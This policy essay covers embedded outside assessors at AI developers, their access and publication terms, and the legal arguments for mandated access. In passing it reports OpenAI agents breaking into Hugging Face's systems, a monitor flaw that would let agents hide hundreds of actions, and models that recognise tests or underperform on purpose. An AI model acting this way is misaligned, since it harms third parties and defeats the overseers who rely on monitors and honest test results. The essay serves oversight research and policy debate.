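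Goyal and colleagues cite the investigation as an example of how little authority an auditor may have, even after a serious incident. METR called it an excellent precedent. The investigation's terms support Goyal and colleagues' view, but OpenAI did give the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts within three weeks, though it had no legal duty to provide any.

### Deeper access, shorter report

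Redwood and METR were already working inside OpenAI on a separate project. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building.

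The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. The company's own staff had missed the weaknesses, so providing computers and escorts for the researchers was probably worth the money.

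OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, in October. A shorter public report made sense because a detailed account of how to evade a monitor is dangerous to publish while people can still use it. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and it's harder to see why the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, they had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure but published a long report with a statement about redactions.

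### Promises in September

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting outside assessors. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by promising "employee-like access", according to thezvi. Within days of Amodei's statement, OpenAI also said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

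Neither phrase has a settled meaning. Employees can usually read internal discussions, ask colleagues questions without arranging it in advance, and follow up on something odd they find while looking for something else. But they may have no access to a particular model or its weights. An employee-like assessor might therefore see fewer activations than one with a narrow contract for white-box testing, but would have a much better chance of learning that a problem exists.

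In the same month, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". As one of its four safety measures, the companies promised to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. Reuters notes that the Accord does not specify how. A company could apparently keep this promise by letting an assessor read its safety policy and interview a manager, but not run prompts on its models.

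By then Anthropic had chosen its first embedded assessor, Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. NPR reported that the assessors would have employee-like access. But Anthropic said it was still working out what they could see and how they would report it, so nobody could yet compare the arrangement with Amodei's promise.

The choice also raised a question about Faculty's independence. Anthropic (2025) had announced a business group with Accenture the previous December, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, it would be criticising a product that its parent company, Accenture, helps to sell. Faculty might still do honest work, and its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical. When NPR asked about the conflict, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture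 referred the reporter to press releases that did not mention it.

### Who approves the findings?

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what embedded assessors could publish. The companies feared that assessors would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the assessors at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One of the sources said that Anthropic's position with some assessors seemed to have softened by 8 October.

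Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that assessors it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. This is a substantial exception to Amodei's promise. New firms are more likely to reveal a secret by accident, but also less able to object when a developer removes something embarrassing. If Anthropic counts Faculty as new, the exception could cover its first embedded assessment.

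OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it redacts confidential information as standard practice and that assessors can disclose whether it made major redactions. This does not match that summer's terms. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the team that tested OpenAI's monitoring system could not independently disclose redactions. OpenAI may have changed its policy by October, or its standard practice may have had exceptions.

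Everyone in the dispute accepts some redaction, but they disagree about who decides what is confidential. The decision is difficult because the same fact can matter to a competitor and to someone judging the model's risk. A contract that Reuters saw barred an assessor from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under such a clause, a developer can make a conclusion look unsupported by removing the evidence for it, even without the right to approve the whole report.

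### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company said the four would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the Accord.

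| Assessor | Task | Duration | What it can examine | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems | Approved employees; others after OpenAI has been told | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
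| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not specified | Replies from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | Not specified | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | Researchers who can provide context | One report, on released models only, with redactions |
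| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Not specified | Model internals, with its own interpretability tools | OpenAI's researchers are its main audience | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose announced task clearly involves reading a model's internals. It is also the least like an auditor, because its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. thezvi thought it looked a lot like contract work. The other three may get activations if their tests require them, but the published descriptions mostly concern checkpoints, transcripts and documents. Transluce, for example, will have more time than Charnock and colleagues' lowest access level requires and will see internal test material that they assign to a higher level. But its announced access to the models' workings doesn't go beyond the chain of thought.

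Apollo's team of six is the largest announced. If all six work full-time, they will put in about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. They will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims are hard to establish. The third covers a very large number of transcripts, and OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons.

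OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which would let readers discount a claim whose evidence OpenAI had removed. This is a clear improvement on the summer's monitoring test.

A stricter rule applies to information from employees. Apollo may publish something it learned in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer chatting over lunch may be wrong. But an assessor often learns from a remark which records to request, and if she doesn't get them, she can publish what she heard only if OpenAI confirms it. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

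Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the contracts. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and pays for computing power and equipment, but not for the work. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. This is a kind of tiered disclosure, though the announcement doesn't mention a regulator among the recipients.

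The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will have access to at least one. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal and not intended for release, so under these terms much of what METR published about it would have reached only OpenAI and its board. Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping unreleased products secret, but an agent that breaks into another company's systems does the same damage whether or not it has been released.

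METR's assessment is narrower than the one it proposed in October, which was a broad survey of misalignment meant to establish the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, METR wanted assessors ideally to have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to less. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run, but it needs a new agreement to follow a problem into another run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

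### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce, one of four assessors given access to OpenAI, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which might discourage employees from sharing bad news.

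In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Granting access to Slack is difficult because company chat contains much that is unrelated to safety, including private matters. But OpenAI could have offered partial access, such as to the channels where staff discuss the training run under assessment.

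A different objection is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded assessor's main job. Apollo comes closest, because it will examine whether safeguards would catch a subversive model. But a company could have an excellent monitor and still release a model before the review its own rules require.

The agreements came soon after OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were listed first and second on the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, and Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed the three for sharing information inappropriately during a safety collaboration with outsiders.

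The employees have said that OpenAI is retreating from its promise. Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he saw assessors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why, given Altman's public commitment, and said nobody had a good answer. Korbak wrote that OpenAI was treating "employee-like access" as an "awkward overpromise". These statements are about the assessments and don't establish whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, the remaining staff have a new reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor, even one OpenAI has invited.

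### Results still to come

Transluce's pilot begins in early December and should end in January 2027, with a longer one to follow. Apollo's four months will run into the spring. So far, the published findings from work inside OpenAI come from the two projects in July and August.

Those projects are good evidence that voluntary access can uncover things a developer has missed, and that an assessor can sometimes get more by asking, but they are poor evidence about what happens when a developer would rather not know. The Hugging Face attack was already public when OpenAI invited METR in, so OpenAI was under pressure not to refuse. A company that finds something alarming in a model nobody has heard of is under no such pressure, because outsiders would not know there was anything to investigate.

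The sample is also small. The embedded programmes belong to two of the Accord's six corporate signatories, and nearly all the published detail concerns OpenAI. OpenAI's terms look restrictive partly because the company and its assessors have disclosed them. A company that admitted no outside assessors would avoid this criticism from journalists because it would have no such contract.

The coming reports will need careful reading. If METR finds little misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run, that will not show how much occurred in the smaller ones. If Transluce reports that OpenAI granted every request, readers will need to know what Transluce asked for, since an assessor may not request access it expects to be refused.

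## Should access be required rather than optional?

An assessor who works by invitation sees only what the developer agrees to show her, and a developer that invites nobody owes no explanation. A legal duty could change both. The argument for one has four premises:

1. A developer knows far more about its model than anyone outside the company.
2. The developer chooses what to reveal and who checks it.
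3. Openness costs a developer time, money or reputation when its rivals stay closed.
4. Outsiders cannot check some important safety claims from a model's outputs alone.

If all four premises are true, developers will tend to reveal too little, and outsiders cannot make up for it by asking the model more questions. The law should require access only if a fifth premise is also true: the benefit of being able to check these claims outweighs the drawbacks of access.

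The contracts that assessors signed in 2026 make the first two premises hard to dispute. In *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*, a legal fellow at the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, objects to companies "deciding what the public gets to know about them".

The best evidence for the third premise is what happened to earlier promises. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties non-profit, wrote to a California working group on frontier AI in 2025 that competition had already led some companies to reveal less. Google, for example, had promised in 2023 to publish a report with every significant new model and had not kept the promise. CDT expects the pressure to grow because more capable models earn more, so each week of delay costs more, and because their dangerous abilities are more embarrassing to disclose. But competition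 does not always make developers more secretive. CDT also cites Stanford's transparency index, on which the average developer's score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, when most such disclosure was voluntary.

The fourth premise applies to fewer claims than it may seem. Outputs are enough to measure a fairness gap, but not to show whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. The argument therefore supports requiring access to internals to answer particular questions, but gives little support to a general right to inspect them.

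CDT accepts most of this reasoning but does not demand a mandate. It asked the working group to consider how to "incentivize" developers to let qualified outsiders test models before release. The FRONTIER Act would go further by entitling licensed assessors to the systems and records they reasonably need. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) also proposes a legal duty, but only to publish. It argues that a law would stop developers from withdrawing the safety frameworks and system cards they now publish voluntarily. Anthropic already publishes both, so the law would require Anthropic to change little and would bind its rivals.

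### Would silence give a bad model away?

An opponent can accept that developers withhold information and still expect market pressure to make them disclose it. Matt Perault, who works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, suggests in *AI Model Facts* that companies might compete to offer the most helpful transparency. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published a precise version of this idea, which economists call unraveling.

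Suppose every developer knows its model's safety score, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and can prove it for free. Buyers pay more for safer models. If nobody publishes, buyers assume each model scores the average, 50, so every developer with a score above 50 gains by publishing. Buyers then know the unpublished scores are all below 50 and assume 25, so every developer with a score above 25 publishes. This continues until only the developer with the worst model hasn't published, and buyers can infer its score.

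Publishing usually has a cost, though. Let it cost a developer the equivalent of c points, in delay or lost secrets. Developers below some threshold t now stay silent, and buyers assume that they score t/2 on average. A developer exactly at the threshold gains nothing by publishing, so

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

At a cost of 10 points, every developer that scores below 20 stays silent. At 50 points, nobody publishes.

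Unraveling also stops early if some developers have an innocent reason for silence, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose that publishing is free again, but a share p of developers have no score because no assessor has examined their model, and buyers can't tell them from developers with a bad score. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the threshold is the point where a developer's own score equals the average that buyers assume for all the silent ones:

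t = √p / (1 + √p).

If a quarter of developers have no score, any developer scoring in the bottom third of the scale can withhold its score without standing out. This is a particular problem for model internals, because evidence from activations does not exist until someone examines them. A developer that suspects the results would be bad can choose never to commission the examination, and then truthfully say it has no results to disclose.

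Buyers also have to notice when a seller discloses nothing and draw the right conclusion. Before the US made nutrition labels compulsory in 1994, low-fat salad dressings carried them and most high-fat dressings did not, so shoppers could have guessed that a dressing without a label was high in fat. But the economist Alan Mathios found that the fattiest dressings lost market share once they had to carry a label, which suggests that many shoppers had not guessed. Buyers of AI models have a harder task because, as CDT points out, companies measure the same risk by different methods.

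A more basic problem is that buyers protect only themselves. Hugging Face was a bystander when OpenAI's agents broke into it, and the model behind most of the attack was not on sale, so no customer could have punished OpenAI by refusing to buy it. Competition may well lead developers to disclose information about accuracy or reliability, which customers want, but we have much less reason to expect it to lead them to disclose evidence about harm to everyone else.

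### Objections to a duty

Many methods for reading internals are immature. The evidence on probes suggests that this is a stronger argument against giving the methods' results legal force than against letting assessors examine internals. Supporters can add that outsiders cannot improve these methods on the most capable models without access to those models. CDT argues more generally that the evidence policymakers need will develop too slowly unless they act to obtain it.

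A detailed statute could also lock in today's techniques. Anthropic warns that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. A legislature writing rules in 2025 might have guaranteed assessors the raw chain of thought and considered that sufficient, just before models became harder to monitor that way. Drafters can avoid this by entitling assessors to whatever access a question requires, without naming a technique. That wording would lead to disputes over what the question requires, as would the word "systems" in the FRONTIER Act. A regulator that published a list of required access and revised it every year would leave less to dispute and keep up with new techniques better than a legislature.

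Access also gives thieves more ways in. Making it compulsory adds to this risk because the developer can no longer turn away an assessor whose security is poor. A law could address most of this objection by requiring assessors to pass security checks and to work on the developer's premises or through a restricted interface.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that qualified assessors are scarce and that many of the organisations employing them are small and depend on the companies they assess. If a law created more work than competent assessors could do, developers would hire incompetent ones. Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. At 0.05 per cent of capital spending, each of the top companies would have paid about $10 million to $50 million in 2025, roughly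 what a large American company pays its financial auditors. Requiring access would also create steady work, which should attract more people to the profession, though probably not for several years.

The history of boiler inspection gives some support to opponents of required access. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed someone, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, though no law required them to. It grew into the inspection bodies now called TÜV. But brewery owners had a strong reason to pay for inspection because an explosion would destroy their own property, whereas an AI developer may lose much less than the people its model harms.

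Perault's main objection is that fixed costs fall hardest on start-ups, which may not employ a lawyer. A $500,000 audit would take 5 per cent of a company's revenue if it earns $10 million a year, but 0.0025 per cent if it earns $20 billion. If small companies then fail or sell themselves to large ones, the market becomes more concentrated. The obvious answer is to exempt small companies, and Anthropic suggests possible thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in research or capital spending. This would solve most of the problem, but it would also exempt a small company that builds a dangerous model.

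Perault would instead require every developer of a base model to publish a short fact sheet listing the model's release date, training data cutoff and supported languages, the company's headquarters, a link to its terms of service and perhaps some standard test results. A start-up could fill this in within a day or so. The sheet would help customers choose a product, but none of it is relevant to the fourth premise.

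### Trade secrets as property

The US Constitution restricts how the government can obtain or publish a company's secrets. The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned health and safety data that pesticide makers had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency before selling a product. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it takes one.

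Whether the agency had taken Monsanto's data depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted them. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. From 1978, the statute set out how the agency might use and disclose data, so companies that submitted data after that knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for the right to sell their products.

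A legislature that wants to require access to model internals should announce the terms before developers build the models, and should not promise secrecy that it may later withdraw. Applying a rule to existing models is riskier. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* raises this problem for AB 2013, a California law on training data that also covers systems released before it passed.

American developers might also argue that the bargain in *Monsanto* does not apply to them because they don't need to register a model before selling it. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a government benefit granted in exchange for part of the growers' crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that pesticides are dangerous, while raisins are a healthy snack. Courts have not yet decided which product an AI model more closely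 resembles, though a model that can help with cyberattacks looks more like a pesticide.

The recent ruling closest to tiered disclosure is *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Oregon requires drug makers to report costs, profits and reasons for large price increases to a state agency. The agency publishes the reports but leaves out trade secrets, unless the public interest requires their disclosure. PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association, argued that any use of this exception would be an unconstitutional taking. The court disagreed, applying a test that weighs the economic impact, the company's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

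PhRMA had to challenge the exception in the abstract because Oregon had never published information that a company claimed as a trade secret. Oregon's experience also shows that companies readily claim secrecy when the law lets them. By May 2020, manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report.

The ruling may not last. PhRMA (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to review it, arguing that it prevents drug makers from ever claiming a taking of their trade secrets. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its view, as Moreno (2026) reported in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. The AI company xAI has also filed a brief, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026).

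Requiring developers to admit assessors to their offices raises a separate question about property rights. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter it. But the Court also wrote that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings, citing *Monsanto*. Assessing a model's safety fits that exception fairly well, particularly if the law makes access a condition of a licence.

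### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. American courts apply three levels of scrutiny to laws that compel disclosure.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about Ohio's requirement that lawyers who advertised "no recovery, no fee" terms mention that a losing client might still owe court costs. A law passes this test if it requires purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service, serves a legitimate purpose and does not impose an undue burden. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to other commercial speech, requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Strict scrutiny is the most demanding test, and few laws survive it.

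Perault thinks many AI transparency proposals would face the strictest test and fail. He relies on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated categories of content such as hate speech. The court held that the reports forced companies to express a view on politically charged topics. CDT, which supports disclosure, cites the same case as a reason to draft transparency laws carefully.

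Later rulings on compelled disclosure help both sides. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's reporting duties under intermediate scrutiny. On 9 November 2026, it ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. According to the National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026), the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. The court found that the state probably could not require them to report emissions by their suppliers and customers, or to make subjective, forward-looking judgments about climate risk.

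This suggests that requiring AI developers to report results is safer than requiring them to make predictions. "Activations suggested test awareness in 29 per cent of transcripts" is a factual statement about the company's own product, though critics might call the method controversial, whereas "This model poses a low risk of catastrophe" is a judgment about the future. So Perault is probably right to doubt some compulsory risk assessments, but his argument is much weaker against factual reports. *Sanchez* is only a preliminary ruling, and either side could seek further review.

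xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, since renamed SpaceXAI, is testing the same line with AB 2013. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data that covers twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether they contain personal information. In a complaint filed in December 2025, the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. xAI also argues that the law compels speech and is too vague.

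In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law while xAI's case continued. He found that the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech, because they help people decide which model to use or rely on, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He accepted that training data could be a trade secret but thought xAI had described its own data only in general terms. Mondaq reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without suing.

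The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges seemed sceptical of the challenge, though one asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still had to publish their summaries, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Even a win for California at this stage would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

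AB 2013 doesn't cover weights or architecture, so the decision in xAI's lawsuit won't directly determine whether a state can require access to a model's internals. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws.

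A duty to let someone examine a model may avoid much of the objection to compelled speech, because the developer opens an interface and need not say anything. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools challenged a statute that required them to admit military recruiters if their universities wanted federal funds. The Supreme Court held that the statute regulated what the schools did, not what they said. The comparison with model access would be weaker if the developer also had to write explanations for the assessor or publish the assessor's report.

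### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements could also restrict a mandate, mainly for countries that want access to foreign models. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, between the US, Mexico and Canada, bars each country from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of letting another member's companies sell or use their software there. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a Pacific agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the UK but not the US, has a similar rule.

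Neither the USMCA rule nor the CPTPP rule would stop a government from requiring its own companies to open their models. The US could impose any duty on OpenAI without breaching the USMCA, while Canada might have to justify the same duty. The CPTPP would not protect OpenAI if an American company owned the software, because the US is not a member.

These clauses probably do not cover the most useful kinds of access. Including weights would stretch the ordinary meaning of "source code", and including activations or gradients would stretch it further. A developer could argue that weights express an algorithm, which in the USMCA means a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem, but the clause covers only algorithms expressed in source code. No trade panel has decided the question.

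The exceptions also differ. The USMCA lets a regulator or court require source code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The CPTPP has no equivalent, but its ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. Both agreements have general exceptions for measures necessary to protect human life or health, and for essential security interests. Under the USMCA, a government would have a good defence for letting a regulator inspect one foreign model after an incident, but a weaker one for a law that gave private assessors permanent access to every foreign developer's code.

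### Is confidential access easier to defend?

Access should be required in most cases. A trade secret survives when a regulator or assessor reads it under a duty of confidence, but publication destroys it. Confidential examination also requires the developer to say less, and the USMCA's exception requires safeguards against disclosure.

Secrecy does not remove every constitutional problem, however. Perault points out that in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit objected to a law that made companies write assessments of risks to children, even though the assessments went only to the government. The court objected because the law compelled companies to express opinions, so a requirement to predict catastrophic risks might also be unconstitutional, even if companies sent the predictions privately to a regulator.

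An official's demand for access may also count as a search under the Fourth Amendment. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotel owners must have a chance to contest a demand for their guest records in front of a neutral decision-maker. An AI law should give developers a similar chance and require a decision within days, so that the challenge ends while the model is still in use.

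### Three designs between a mandate and a free choice

A legislature could require access only when something suggests a model is dangerous. The trigger might be the amount of computing power used in training, a high score on a test of dangerous abilities, or a serious incident. Triggers keep the burden off most developers, but a low test score is a poor reason to waive the requirement if the model might be underperforming on purpose. Computing power is harder to disguise but is a weaker indicator of risk. An incident is good evidence of danger, but it is available only after harm has occurred.

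In October 2026, Anthropic supported another risk-based power when it told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block seriously risky models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). The court would need evidence of the risk, and without a right of access, the state might have to rely on evidence that the developer had chosen to collect.

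The developer could instead be required to grant an accredited assessor's request or publish its reason for refusing. British company law has used a similar rule, "comply or explain", for corporate governance since the 1990s. The developer would keep control of its model but could no longer refuse quietly. In the unraveling model, the rule reduces innocent silence. If the share of developers with no score fell from a quarter to 1 in 100, only developers scoring in the bottom eleventh of the scale could still hide, instead of the bottom third.

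Developers would probably learn to write "for security reasons" on every refusal, so a useful rule would require them to name the access they had refused and explain why a safer arrangement would not work. *Stolfi* is encouraging because the Ninth Circuit upheld a duty to explain price rises, which is quite close to a duty to explain refusals. But one of the three judges dissented on that point, and PhRMA wants the Supreme Court to consider it, among other questions. Explanations also help only if somebody acts on them, and customers may not care, for the same reason that they do not punish harm to bystanders.

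Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the regulator demand access. This approach costs nothing until the regulator uses it, and the regulator can choose methods to suit the case. It also fits the USMCA exception better than the other two designs. But the regulator may not know when to demand access, or may choose not to. Examining a few randomly chosen models each year would help.

| Objection | Duty triggered by risk | Grant access or explain the refusal | Access on a regulator's demand |
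|---|---|---|---|
| Methods are immature | Partly answered: access comes when even weak evidence is worth having | Answered: the developer can give this as its reason | Partly answered: the regulator can wait until a method suits the question |
| Rules fix today's techniques | Answered only if officials can revise the trigger and the access it brings | Answered: assessors request what is useful at the time | Answered: the regulator chooses the method in each case |
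| Access widens the attack surface | Partly answered: fewer models, but the ones most worth stealing | Answered, though developers may exaggerate the danger | Mostly answered: few examinations, under official security rules |
| Assessors are scarce | Partly answered: less work, but it may arrive all at once | Partly answered: developers can turn down requests, but must answer each one | Mostly answered, if the regulator has expert staff |
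| Fixed costs fall on small developers | Mostly answered: few of them would meet the trigger | Mostly answered: a refusal costs little to write | Mostly answered: only those the regulator selects would pay |
| Compelled speech | Depends on what the trigger requires | Not answered: the law compels an explanation | Mostly answered: the developer opens the model and publishes nothing |

A legislature could also combine the designs. Companies would have to grant assessors' ordinary requests or explain why they refused, and a regulator could order access if a refusal was unconvincing or an incident had occurred. During the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR's team could not prompt the internal model because OpenAI had encrypted and deactivated it. Under the combined rule, OpenAI could have given the same reason, but a regulator could then have ordered the company to restore the model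 long enough for testing.

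## What would a workable minimum contain?

A rule that developers must grant ordinary requests or explain a refusal must define an ordinary request. Three published proposals offer a starting point: Anthropic's 2025 transparency standards, Perault's fact sheet, and AEF-1, the voluntary standard for assessment conditions. AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, and its full title includes the phrase "minimum operating conditions" in reference to independent evaluations.

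### Three proposals compared

Anthropic's standards would require the largest developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks and certify that they follow it. These risks include those from a model that acts on its own against people's interests. The developers would also have to publish a system card for each model and update it after any substantial revision. Perault would not require a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model to describe the original model.

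AEF-1 sets conditions for a particular evaluation. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the assessor should have at least open-ended queries (and ideally access to internals), enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and freedom to choose her methods and present her results.

| Item | Anthropic's standards | AI Model Facts | AEF-1 | About internals? |
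|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product facts, such as release date and languages | No | Yes | No | No |
| Safety policy | Public framework, with a certificate of compliance | No | No | No |
| Test results | System card | Well-established benchmarks | The assessor's methods and results | Only if the tests used internals |
| Outside access to the model | No | No | Enough for the question: queries at least, internals ideally | Yes |
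| Time and computing power | No | No | Enough for thorough testing | Indirectly |
| Control of conclusions | No | No | The assessor's | No |
| Assessor's independence | No | No | No control by the developer; disclosure of conflicts | No |
| Accuracy | Ban on lying about compliance | Duty to correct known errors | Published checklist | No |

Only one row is directly about internals, and only AEF-1 has an entry in it. A system card can report what a developer found in a model's activations, as Anthropic's own cards do, but Anthropic's standards don't require a card to mention activations.

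AEF-1 includes a useful condition, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, that an assessor needs "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Querying the model might therefore be enough to answer one question, while another requires access to its activations. But AEF-1 only determines whether an evaluation meets the standard, and does not oblige developers to give assessors access.

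The three proposals overlap very little. All of them would give outsiders some test results or methods, and all include some way to keep published information accurate. None gives a regulator anything that the public doesn't get, or specifies what a developer should do when an assessor's finding contradicts its advertising.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), fills some of these gaps. It would allow only time-limited redactions on listed grounds and let assessors contact the company's board directly. Its fifth condition would give assessors access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees. That access would be valuable in a voluntary programme, but it is too much for a legal minimum, because an assessor with one narrow question rarely needs it and each extra permission adds a security risk.

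### Who counts as independent?

AEF-1's rules on independence are weaker than its rules on access. Its checklist question is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. He cites METR's assessment of Anthropic that autumn, where one evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job. The scientific journal PNAS treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

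AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the assessor but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that no public information shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

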